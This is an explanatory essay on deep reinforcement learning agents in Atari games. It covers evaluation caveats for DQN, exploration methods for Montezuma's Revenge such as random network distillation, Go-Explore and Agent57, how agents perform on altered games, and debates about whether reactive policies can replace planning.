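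*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) started the DQN from 100 positions in each game, taken from a professional player's play, that the agent might never have reached on its own. From these human starts, its median score over the 49 games was 47.5%, about half the original figure. It still scored 1,149% on Breakout, but it fell from 1,708% to 246% on Boxing and from 43% to 7% on Alien. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where it had scored about 70% and 67% in the original test, it did worse than random play.

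The human-start test allowed up to 30 minutes of play instead of five and used new human scores, so the two medians are not strictly comparable. The new human scores were no more reliable than the old ones; on Video Pinball, the professional scored less than the random player. Still, a longer time limit can't explain why an agent that had done fairly well on Asterix fell below random play. On some games, the DQN had learned responses to the screen that worked only in situations like those in its training.

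Each 2015 score also came from the best network saved during a single training run. Machado and colleagues trained the DQN five times on each game with sticky actions, and reported the average score over the last 100 training games. After the full 200 million frames, it averaged 1,486 on Seaquest and 824 on Space Invaders, compared with 5,286 and 1,976 in 2015. On the human scale, the new averages would be about 7% and 45%, instead of 26% and 121%. Sticky actions had made almost no difference on either game, so most of the gap probably comes from the other changes in method, such as not picking the best network.

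These choices can matter as much as the learning algorithm. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the stricter rules, its median score relative to the world records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop is nearly as large as the difference they found between Rainbow and DQN under the same training. Evaluation rules still vary between papers. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports final scores with sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions, but notes that most research with sticky actions still gives the agent only the actions that have an effect in the game being played.

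### How far simple features can go

The DQN did better than earlier methods on 43 games, but its advantage is less clear because the earlier agents had much less training. Liang and colleagues tested how well a simpler agent could do with a similar amount of play. They kept learned action values but replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of features they designed themselves.

Their program looks for blobs, which are patches of neighbouring pixels in one colour. Each feature is a yes-or-no fact about the blobs:

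- whether a blob of a certain colour is in a certain part of the screen
- whether two blobs of certain colours are a certain distance apart, in a certain direction
- whether a blob is at a certain distance and direction from where another blob was five frames earlier

There are about 115 million possible features, though most never occur in any game. The program computes an action's Q-value by adding up the learned weights of the features that are present. It can represent "the ball is just above the paddle and moving left", but it can only combine such facts by adding their weights.

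The Pong results show how much each idea contributed. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and the best of the older feature sets had averaged about −17, though with less training. Using relative positions alone gave a score of 10.9, adding movement raised it to 18.9, and replacing single pixels with blobs raised it to 20.1. DQN scored 18.9.

Liang and colleagues trained their agent 24 times on each game. The middle run by score beat the DQN's single run on 21 of the 49 games, and the best run beat it on 32. The middle run passed 75% of the human score on 20 games and the best run on 34, compared with 29 for the DQN. Comparing the best of 24 runs with a single run favours their simpler agent, though the DQN's score was also the best of about 50 tests during training. Liang and colleagues judged their agent competitive but probably slightly worse overall.

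On many of these games, then, good play requires little more than noticing where objects are relative to each other, how they are moving and which action has worked in similar situations. The DQN's achievement still wasn't trivial, because it learned its own features from pixels, whereas people worked out the blob features by studying why the DQN did well. The DQN also did much better on games where the player has to take in the whole screen. In Breakout, it scored 401, while the simpler agent averaged 47 and reached 190 in its best run. Pairs of blobs can't easily describe the shape of a wall with a tunnel in it, so the DQN's advantage there may well have come from better perception.

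### What the test could not settle

The results on 49 games showed that one learning method can produce skilful control from raw pixels across a wide range of tasks that nobody designed for it. Criticisms of the benchmark undermine many of the individual scores, but not this finding. Before 2015, it was far from obvious that a neural network could learn such control reliably from rewards alone.

The test was not designed to detect planning, and it provides little evidence about the three behavioural signs of planning that Guez and colleagues proposed. The agent was tested on the same game it had trained on, so it met few truly unfamiliar situations. It met some when it started from positions taken from human play, and its results there were uneven. It needed 38 days of play, while the human tester had two hours but also a lifetime of experience with objects and games. Whether the agent improved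 with more thinking time could not be tested, because it always chooses an action with exactly one pass through the network.

Even the zero on Montezuma's Revenge is hard to interpret. The game might require deliberation, or the DQN might just have been unable to learn from rewards it so rarely found. When Machado and colleagues retested the DQN, it occasionally reached a reward in the game but never learned to do so consistently. The simpler agent from Liang and colleagues scored points in all 24 of its runs, with an average of 778 and a best of 2,508, more than half the tester's 4,367. That agent only adds up weights for the blobs on the screen, so at least the first part of the game does not require look-ahead.

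## Were the games it failed later won by planning?

Later agents learned to play the games the DQN had failed at, but mostly without planning. In Montezuma's Revenge, scores rose because agents explored better, gave more weight to distant rewards and trained for much longer. The method closest to an exception is Go-Explore, which searches during training.

### The first room

The player starts in one of 24 rooms and has to fetch a key, scoring nothing before reaching it. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the route at about 70 actions. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that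 walking off a platform or touching the enemy, a skull, is fatal.

Suppose only ten of those choices mattered, and exactly one of the 18 joystick actions was right each time. A player acting at random would have a 1 in 18¹⁰ chance of getting all ten right, or about 1 in 3.6 trillion. At the DQN's 15 decisions a second, one success would take about 75,000 years of attempts on average.

The real odds of reaching the key by random play are far better, because several joystick actions often have the same effect, a jump can start slightly early or late, and a player who pauses on a ladder can carry on climbing. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) reported that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, or roughly nine hours of play. They treated the route as five obstacles and multiplied the chances of passing each one.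 For example, if random play passed each obstacle one time in 14, it would reach the key about once in 540,000 attempts.

A player acting at random for all 50 million of the DQN's training decisions would therefore find the key about 100 times. For this reason, Burda, Edwards and colleagues argued in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that the early agents did not necessarily fail because they explored too little. But 100 successes are very few to learn from. At that rate, the DQN's memory of a million records would contain about two moves that earned the key, and each update uses only 32 records.

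### Four possible causes

The DQN's zero could have had any of these causes, or several at once:

- It explored too little, and so rarely or never found a reward.
- It had too little memory. The DQN sees only the last fifth of a second. The screen shows how many keys the player is carrying, but not which doors the player has opened in other rooms.
- The rewards were too distant. With a discount factor of 0.99, a key 70 decisions away still counts for about half its value, so this matters little in the first room. A reward one minute away counts for almost nothing.
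- It could not plan. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but only once, and the last room is behind two doors. The player must pass by easier doors, which would give points immediately, to save keys for later.

The puzzle of the keys seems the most likely to need deliberation. Each later method changed some of these factors and not others, which gives some evidence about which ones mattered.

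### Paying the agent to find new things

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest version counts visits to each state and shrinks the bonus as the count rises. This fails on Atari because almost every screen differs slightly from every earlier one, so nearly all the counts would be zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with a pseudo-count. A program estimates the probability ρ of seeing a given screen, learns from that screen once, and then makes a new estimate, ρ′. A familiar screen hardly changes the estimate, whereas a new one changes it a lot. The pseudo-count is

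N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the estimate rises from 1% to 1.1%, for example, the pseudo-count N is about 10. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), so it was 0.5 for an entirely new screen and about 0.005 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 100.

With this bonus, a version of the DQN learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half as many as the DQN had trained on. Bellemare and colleagues had also changed the learning targets to include the rewards that actually followed each move. This improved results even without the bonus, so poor exploration wasn't the DQN's only limitation.

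Burda and colleagues measured novelty with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent visits, and its prediction error is the bonus. The error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees more like them.

An alternative is to reward the agent when it fails to predict the next screen, but it can then earn rewards forever from anything random. Burda and colleagues tested this with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. An agent near the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next room, so it went back and forth between the two and averaged 400 points.

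Random network distillation averaged 8,152 after nearly 2 billion frames, just over a year of continuous play, compared with the human average of 4,753 used in these later comparisons. Agents that Burda and colleagues trained on the bonus alone, without access to the score, still found more than half the rooms. This is strong evidence that exploration was a major obstacle. However, a standard model-free method with no bonus averaged 2,497 after similar training, so the DQN's zero also reflected its learning method and shorter training.

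Even with the bonus, the best agent only occasionally finished the level, though it often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Burda and colleagues concluded that the extra reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the points the agent lost by not using them.

Researchers are still improving these bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed network's single output with samples from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that different states have independent distributions, which may not be true when one neural network produces them all.

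### Longer memory and more distant rewards

Burda and colleagues also tested the effect of memory, using a recurrent network, which carries information from one decision to the next. The agent with memory did worse than the one without at a discount factor of 0.99 but better at 0.999, where a reward one minute away still counts for about 41% of its full value. Raising the discount factor also helped the agent without memory. Memory seems to have been useful mainly when distant rewards carried substantial weight.

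R2D2, a recurrent descendant of the DQN, beat the human score on 52 of 57 Atari games, as Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues reported in *Agent57* (2020). The games that the best agents still failed tended to have very rare or very late rewards. In Skiing, for example, the player receives the time penalty for each missed gate only at the end. R2D2 beat the human score there with a discount factor of 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable on other games.

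*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) added two kinds of novelty bonus to R2D2. One rewards screens that differ from those seen earlier in the same game, which gives the agent a reason to revisit every room in each new game. The other, random network distillation, fades over the course of training. The agent averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing without demonstrations or hand-designed features.

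Agent57 builds on Never Give Up. It trains 32 policies, which differ in how much they are rewarded for novelty and how heavily they discount future rewards. Before each game, a separate program chooses one of them, mainly according to how well each has scored recently. Agent57 can therefore use a discount factor of 0.9999 on Skiing and a lower one elsewhere.

In 2020, Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. It passed the baseline on 51 of them within 5 billion frames (about two and a half years of play). Montezuma's Revenge took longer, and Skiing took 78 billion frames (about 41 years). Later methods needed much less play on some games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its agent, MEME, scored about 218,000 on Asteroids after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 105,000 after 90 billion. But on Alien, MEME's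 score after 200 million frames was 41,000, far below Agent57's 253,000.

### Returning to a promising place

Salimans and Chen made exploration easier in a more direct way. They recorded one good game and started the agent near its end, just before a reward. Once the agent could match the recorded score from there, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, and they repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning.

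They explained the advantage with the example of a path along a cliff. At every step, one of two actions moves the player forward and the other sends it over the edge. Finding a 20-step path by chance takes about 2²⁰ attempts, or roughly a million. Learning it backwards takes roughly 400 steps, because the number of steps grows only with the square of the path's length.

In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent scored 74,500 after 50 billion frames, slightly more than the 71,500 in the demonstration. With sticky actions, its average fell to 10,000, so it had learned to play but still depended heavily on precise timing. The learning algorithm was a standard model-free one, and it could learn a long series of correct moves once it no longer had to find the whole series by chance.

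Go-Explore finds its own demonstrations. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that earlier agents forgot how to reach promising places, or made random moves on the way back and never arrived. Their program keeps an archive of places it has visited, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a place from the archive, with a preference for those it has visited less.
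2. Return there by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take about 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one is better.

The program decides what counts as a place by shrinking each screen until similar screens look identical. The version in *Go-Explore* stored fixed sequences of actions in this stage, much as the Brute does, and used no neural network.

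A fixed sequence fails when sticky actions change the timing, so Ecoffet and colleagues then trained a neural network with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method. The network learned from the results of ten exploration runs and averaged 43,791 points with sticky actions.

In another version, Ecoffet and colleagues had the program distinguish situations by the room, the player's position, the level and the keys in hand. The trained networks then averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. They also tested a version that walks back to a chosen place instead of restoring a saved state. It averaged 97,728, so the method does not depend entirely on resetting the emulator.

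| Method | Montezuma's Revenge score | Training frames |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | 200 million |
| Count-based bonus | 6,600 in one run | 100 million |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 2 billion |
| Starting from a demonstration | 74,500 (10,000 with sticky actions) | 50 billion |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 20 billion exploring, 10 billion training |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen facts | 1,731,645 | 10 billion exploring, 10 billion training |
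| Agent57 | above 4,753 | more than 5 billion |

The tests were not equally hard. Random network distillation and Go-Explore were tested with sticky actions, while Ecoffet and colleagues noted that Agent57's test was mostly deterministic.

### Did any of these agents deliberate?

Agent57 can use information from much earlier in a game, so it is less purely reactive than the DQN. But it still chooses actions by comparing Q-values, and it has no component designed to predict their effects. The program that picks one of its 32 policies uses past scores, not predictions about the game ahead. Agent57's results can be explained without planning, though they don't rule out some form of it inside the trained network.

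Go-Explore searches during training. It uses the emulator as a perfect model, so it can return to any saved state, try a continuation and keep whatever works best. Training a policy on the results is a form of training-time planning. When the finished network plays, it has no archive or saved states to return to, and it chooses each action with one forward pass.

This division of labour also explains how Go-Explore dealt with the keys. The version with hand-chosen facts treated standing at a door with two keys as a different place from standing there with none, and it explored more often from places where it held more keys, so it could discover what saving keys led to. Its networks regularly got past the first level, which is impossible without saving keys, but the foresight came from the search and the researchers' choice of facts. Because the keys and doors are always in the same places,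 the network only had to learn a solution the search had already found.

Planning at decision time would not have been enough by itself. MuZero, which searches before every move, did no better than random play on Venture, another game with rare rewards, whereas Agent57 beat the human score there. Search is of little use if the agent has never found a reward. A learned model may still help in other ways. An agent in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) scored points in Montezuma's Revenge without any exploration bonus.

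### Choosing among options

Lintunen and Machado's October 2026 paper uses options so that each of the agent's decisions covers more time. An option is a policy for a short stretch of behaviour and a rule for when to stop. "Go right and down the ladder" could be one option. The agent chooses an option as if it were a single action, and the option's policy then controls the joystick until the option ends.

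The Wayfarer agent discovers its options while it learns to play. One network identifies features of the game that change slowly and that the agent can influence. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the network tracked the chicken's height on the screen. When features didn't have to be ones the agent could influence, it tracked the two slowest cars. For each of five such features, Wayfarer learns one option that increases it and another that decreases it. An option has a 20% chance of ending at every step, so it lasts five steps on average.

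Using these options, Wayfarer can reach the first key in a handful of choices instead of about 70. It also used options learned in the first room to climb ladders and avoid skulls in rooms it had never visited. After 200 million frames, as much play as the DQN had, its five runs on Montezuma's Revenge had a mean score of 4,187 and a median of 5,108. The human score was 4,753, and the DQN's was 0. Random network distillation had scored more, but with ten times as much play.

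Wayfarer never achieved a positive score on Pitfall!, and it did much worse than random play on Skiing. Across ten difficult games, learning options multiplied the agent's median human-normalised score by about 2.5 but raised the mean by only about a fifth. A version that used options only to explore was competitive on the games that are hardest to explore, which suggests that exploration accounts for much of the benefit in those games.

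Wayfarer does not plan when it chooses among options this way. It estimates a value for each of its 10 options and 18 ordinary actions and takes the one with the highest value. It does not predict where an option will leave it or compare sequences of options. The agent at the junction chose the same way when it compared 4.05 with 1, except that some of Wayfarer's choices last longer. Options could make planning easier, because an agent that could predict their results would need to look only a few choices ahead to reach the key. Lintunen and Machado list planning with discovered options as future work.

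## What happens when a game or its goal is changed?

Emptying the chest at the junction showed the difference between the reactive agent and the planner, and researchers have run the same kind of test on Atari agents. They train an agent on one version of a game, change something, and measure how well it plays without further training. An agent that plans using the rules should only have to plan again, while one with stored responses will do well only as far as those responses still suit the new version.

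### Altered versions of Breakout

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues compared a planner with a reactive agent on simplified versions of Breakout. The planner learns small rules of cause and effect from experience, for example that hitting a brick of a certain colour earns a point. It picks the earliest future reward that seems reachable, then works backwards through the rules to find actions that lead to it. The reactive agent used A3C, a model-free method from 2016.

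Both agents trained on ordinary Breakout layouts and then played four new versions. These are their average scores:

| Change | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks, which moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

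The planner scored 36.3 on the standard game, and raising the paddle or adding a wall changed its score little. In a further test, hitting bricks of two colours lost a point instead of earning one. These bricks appeared in random places during training but filled one half of the brick wall in the test. The planner aimed for the other half and averaged 5.8. A3C favoured neither half and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 with object information.

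The planner had advantages besides planning. It received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, and its games contained no randomness. Giving A3C similar information closed only a small part of the gap, so the difference in input can't fully explain it. But A3C had trained on just 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the DQN's total, and Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on the standard game. Some of its low scores may be due to poor learning.

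### The modes on the original cartridges

Many Atari games came with alternative modes and difficulty settings. Their designers wanted to entertain people, so the variations don't reflect any researcher's idea of what would trip up an agent. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained the DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games and tested it on nine other versions. They also trained new DQNs on each changed version for equally long, to show what the method could achieve there. Five of the nine comparisons were:

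| Changed version | Trained on default | Trained on changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 |

A person could play every version of Freeway by going up and avoiding the cars, but the DQN learned a narrower strategy. Farebrother and colleagues trained it on one version and tested it at intervals on versions with heavier traffic. Its scores on those versions first rose and then fell, because it initially learned behaviour that was useful in every version and then specialised in the traffic patterns of the version it was trained on.

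Two standard remedies for overspecialisation, switching off random units in the network during training and penalising large weights, helped a little. Together they raised the score with variable-speed cars from 15.8 to 20.6, though results in the other games were mixed. The benefit was greater when the network could continue learning. After another 50 million frames in the heavier traffic, it scored 25.4, whereas networks trained there from the beginning averaged only 7.5 after 100 million. The original training had therefore given the network knowledge that further training could build on, even though the original policy failed when the game changed.

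### Making the games easier

A lower score on a harder game proves little by itself, because people also do worse on harder games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They altered values in the console's memory to freeze, remove or recolour objects. All their agents had trained on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames.

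They also recruited people online and analysed results from 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. Here are the results for people and the DQN on seven of them:

| Game and change | DQN, original | DQN, changed | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
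| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 | 198 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 | 19 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 | 268 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Pong, opponent stays still after its shot | 19 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 238 | 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 997 | 674 |

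The DQN outscored these beginners on all seven original games but on only one of the changed ones. In Pong, the computer opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can play well by judging the ball's height from the opponent's position. That position becomes misleading when the opponent stops moving. In Kangaroo, the player can earn points by punching monkeys or by reaching a young kangaroo at the top of the screen. The agents had learned to fight, and they scored almost nothing once the monkeys were removed, even though the way to the top was now safe.

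The changes affected some agents less than others. IMPALA, a model-free agent with a more complex network, crossed the road 35 times in Freeway when all the cars had stopped, compared with 33 in the original. But it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Changes of colour barely affected agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels, but most changes to the gameplay still reduced their performance.

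The comparison with people has weaknesses. Only eight or nine people played each game, so the human averages are rough. People also played the changed version after half an hour of practice and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. That might explain part of the human improvement, but it can't explain why an agent's performance should collapse when its game becomes easier.

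Newer work supports this finding. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt many Atari games so that researchers could change features that they couldn't change through the console's memory, such as the positions of ladders. The team then trained PPO, a standard model-free method, on 15 of the rebuilt games. PPO's scores fell under most changes, including those that made the games simpler.

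### The Frostbite challenge

Frostbite had already become a standard example in this debate. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, which temporarily stops it from adding more. The player can collect fish for extra points, but must avoid bears and other dangers and enter the finished igloo before the temperature reaches zero.

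*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) used the game to argue that the DQN and people learn different things. It first compared their experience. The DQN played for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the professional tester's two hours of practice, but scored less than 10% of the tester's result. An improved version was below 3.5% after 2 hours, close to random play, then reached about 46% after 231 hours and eventually 83%.

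Two of the researchers then tried Frostbite. Each watched two minutes of expert play and practised for no more than 20 minutes. Their best games scored 7,810 and 6,710, compared with the tester's average of 4,335. The trial was informal and compared single games with an average, but it shows how quickly a person can learn what the game is about. A person can also see, without earning points for each piece, that the aim is to build an igloo. The DQN needed the points for each floe, because without them it would have had to complete a whole igloo by luck before learning anything.

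The second part of the argument concerns goals. Somebody who understands Frostbite could immediately try to do any of these things:

- get the lowest possible score
- get as close as possible to 300 points without going over
- beat a friend, but only just, to avoid embarrassing them
- survive for as long as possible, or die as quickly as possible
- finish each level at the last possible moment
- touch every ice floe exactly once
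- teach the friend to play

A planner with a good model could keep its predictions of where each jump leads and change only how it judges the results. The DQN has no such predictions to reuse, because each Q-value combines what will happen with how many points it will bring, and the network can't separate the two. Choosing the action with the lowest Q-value would not reliably produce the lowest score, because each Q-value estimates what follows if the agent goes back to playing for points on the next move. The DQN also couldn't aim for 300 points, since its training counted every gain as 1, whatever its size.

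Greater skill at Frostbite did not make a later DQN more flexible. The agent, tested by Blüml and colleagues, scored 5,431 on the original game, more than the human tester, but only 198 when the floes stood still.

### Do people have an unfair head start?

A reviewer of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* objected that people and the DQN were solving different tasks, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of other problems, many with a similar structure, while the DQN starts from scratch. The researchers agreed and replied that this was their point, since a machine also has to build on earlier knowledge to learn like a person.

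*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) reports an experiment with human players that supports the reviewer's premise. The researchers took a game with ladders and platforms and filled the empty space with similar-looking textures, so that players could no longer tell at a glance where they could walk or climb. This hurt people's play about as much as disguising what the objects were. People therefore learn a game quickly at least partly because they already know things like what ladders are for. Such knowledge would help a reactive player too, so the 500-fold gap in the amount of practice is weak evidence about planning.

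Another reply is that the agents had no reason to learn flexible skills, because they trained on one version of each game. Training on many levels makes it harder to rely on the details of any one. For example, Guez and colleagues trained agents on a large set of box-pushing puzzles, and the agents could solve puzzles they had never seen. But Blüml and colleagues note that agents trained on randomly generated levels can still learn to pursue the wrong thing, and A3C ignored the difference between good and bad bricks even though their positions had varied throughout its training.

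The gap in practice time between agents and people has also narrowed. BBF ("bigger, better, faster"), an agent from 2023, reached human-level scores overall on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It still chooses its actions by their Q-values. An agent can therefore learn quickly without deliberating before each move, but this doesn't show that it could take up a new goal.

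### A real screen and a real joystick

In the usual Atari software, the game waits while the agent chooses an action. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) let the game keep running. They pointed a camera at a small screen and built a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick. It takes about 165 milliseconds, similar to a human reaction time, for a picture to appear, reach the computer and lead to a movement of the joystick. The game advances about ten frames during that delay, which doesn't include the time the network needs to choose an action.

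The agent learns Q-values much like the DQN, but its input also includes a summary of its recent actions. It learned to play all six games tested, including Pong, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, in five and a half hours each. This shows that learning to control a game from pixels does not require a perfect picture and an instant response.

A learned policy's performance can depend on details of the equipment. Javed and colleagues trained policies for six hours on one robot and moved them to another of the same design. Scores fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The rules, screen and goal were the same, so tiny differences in how the joystick moved must have been enough to lower the scores. The policies had compensated for the delay by learning the first robot's timing. When Javed and colleagues let the agent continue learning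 on the second robot in two of the games, its play improved.

Deliberation can also hurt an agent in a real-time game. The longer the agent compares possible futures, the older the information it acts on, so it could miss a ball that a quick response would have hit. Javed and colleagues suggest that an agent might deliberate when a delay would do little harm and react when a delay could be disastrous.

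### What these tests can decide

If an agent can cross moving ice but not stationary ice, it lacks flexible knowledge of Frostbite. But that doesn't prove it wasn't planning, because an agent that plans can still fail if its predictions are wrong. Kansky and colleagues' planner needed a vision system to identify the objects, so it could have failed if that system had missed a red paddle. MuZero, which plans by search, has also sometimes failed to get through mazes it had not trained on.

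Coping with a change doesn't prove that an agent plans. IMPALA crossed the road among stopped cars even though it has no component for looking ahead, and an agent that works from a list of objects can ignore a change of colour because its decisions never depended on colour.

Changing only the goal is a better test of planning because the game looks and behaves as before. An accurate model of the game stays accurate, so bad predictions wouldn't explain a failure. But the agent needs some way to receive the new goal. The DQN's design doesn't provide one, so it can't play for the lowest score instead. For other networks, researchers could supply the goal as an input, train on some goals and test on others. The most informative test goals would be those least like the training goals, since the network might handle the others by blending responses it had already learned.

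## Can a reactive policy stand in for a planner?

The reactive agent kept walking to the empty chest because its table had only one set of values for the junction. Suppose the agent could see from the junction whether the chest was full, and its table had separate values for each case. It would turn left as soon as the chest was empty, as a planner would, while still only looking up numbers.

The same trick works for any task with fixed rules in which the agent can observe the full state. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so every state has at least one best action, and a policy that stores one for each state plays perfectly without looking ahead. The goal can also be an input to the policy. In principle, a reactive policy can therefore always replace a planner in these tasks, though someone still has to find that policy, and it may be impossibly large.

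### Universal plans and the size argument

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed generating such policies automatically. An ordinary planner takes a starting situation and a goal and produces one sequence of actions. Schoppers's planner takes only the goal and produces a universal plan, which gives a reaction for each situation the robot might meet. If a baby moves the toy blocks a robot is stacking, a fixed sequence of actions fails, but a universal plan gives a reaction for the new arrangement.

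Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that universal plans would usually be far too big. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and has to decide only whether to act or wait. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of readings, and a universal plan specifies one of the two actions for each, so the number of possible plans is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. With three sensors, there are 8 combinations and 256 plans. With ten, there are 1,024 combinations, and the number of plans has 309 digits.

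Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that could carry out a plan. A circuit consists of gates, each of which turns two yes-or-no signals into one. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any gate or sensor, so g gates can form at most

16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

different circuits. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit. A typical plan therefore needs at least about 20 million gates with 30 sensors and about 15 billion with 40. The circuit grows almost as fast as the number of situations.

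The same reasoning applies to the DQN. Even if each of the 28,224 pixels in its input could only be black or white, there would be 2²⁸²²⁴ possible inputs. A network with 1.7 million parameters can represent almost none of the possible policies for so many inputs.

Ginsberg doubted that the useful plans would be exceptions. In chess, moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move, so a compact rule for choosing moves seemed unlikely. He accepted approximate universal plans for tasks such as playing a video game, where a quick response is worth an occasional mistake. He suggested that a task is cognitive if an agent can do it better by thinking about it more, which is close to the thinking-time test that Guez and colleagues later proposed.

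Chapman replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions, and that the same argument would prove vision impossible, since a circuit for an arbitrary function of an image grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a much smaller circuit can exploit. Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 362,000 possible starting arrangements. Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks and whose central circuit has 152 gates. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

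Blockhead works by moving a few visual markers around the scene. To dig out a block it needs, it moves a marker to the top of the pile, puts the top block on the table, and repeats until the needed block is clear. The letters on the blocks in the way don't affect what it does, so it takes the same action in an enormous number of arrangements.

The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which has direct access to the program's record of the blocks. The markers also act as a small memory, and Blockhead moves them several times before each action, more times when the pile is taller. A small circuit can handle a pile of any height partly because it runs repeatedly.

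*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as a way to trade memory for time. Schoppers considered both extremes of this tradeoff undesirable but thought quicker responses were worth some extra storage.

For problems written in a standard planning language, a table of best actions is fast to use but may be exponentially large. A program that runs a complete search and outputs only the first action can be small, but it may be extremely slow. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved that no method gives universal plans that are both small and fast for every such problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, collapses. Most theorists expect these classes to be distinct.

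Ginsberg was therefore right that no compact policy exists for planning problems in general, but a particular task may still have one, as Chapman argued. Experiments are needed to find out whether a game such as chess does.

### A fixed number of steps

A neural network is limited by its depth as well as its overall size. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, so the number of layers fixes how many steps the network can perform in sequence. Widening the layers lets the network do more work in each step but doesn't add steps. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for example, examines a 15-layer network from the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network performs the same 15 steps whether the position is a simple recapture or a long forced win.

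For example, suppose a network divides a maze into squares and uses 3 by 3 convolutions, so each layer updates a square using only that square and its eight neighbours. After one layer, the network can mark the squares next to the exit as one step away. After two layers, it can mark their neighbours as two steps away. If the player is 30 squares from the exit, information about the exit takes about 30 layers to reach the player's square.

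If the player is at a fork between two straight corridors and a wall blocks one of them 30 squares away, the network can only guess which to take. After ten layers, the numbers at the fork depend only on what is within ten squares, so they are the same whichever corridor is blocked. The network could choose correctly if it had 30 layers, or if it ran the same ten layers three times and fed each result back in.

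Most game-playing networks can move information across many squares at once. In the DQN, each unit in the third convolutional layer covers 36 by 36 pixels, and the next layer combines information from the whole screen. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, every square can affect every other square in a single layer. Immediate access to information about the far wall is enough for a network to choose between two straight corridors.

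In a winding maze, though, the network also has to work out which squares connect. Whether the player can reach the 30th square on a route depends on whether it can reach the 29th, which depends on the 28th, and so on. Although all the walls are visible at once, no single part of the picture shows that the whole route is open.

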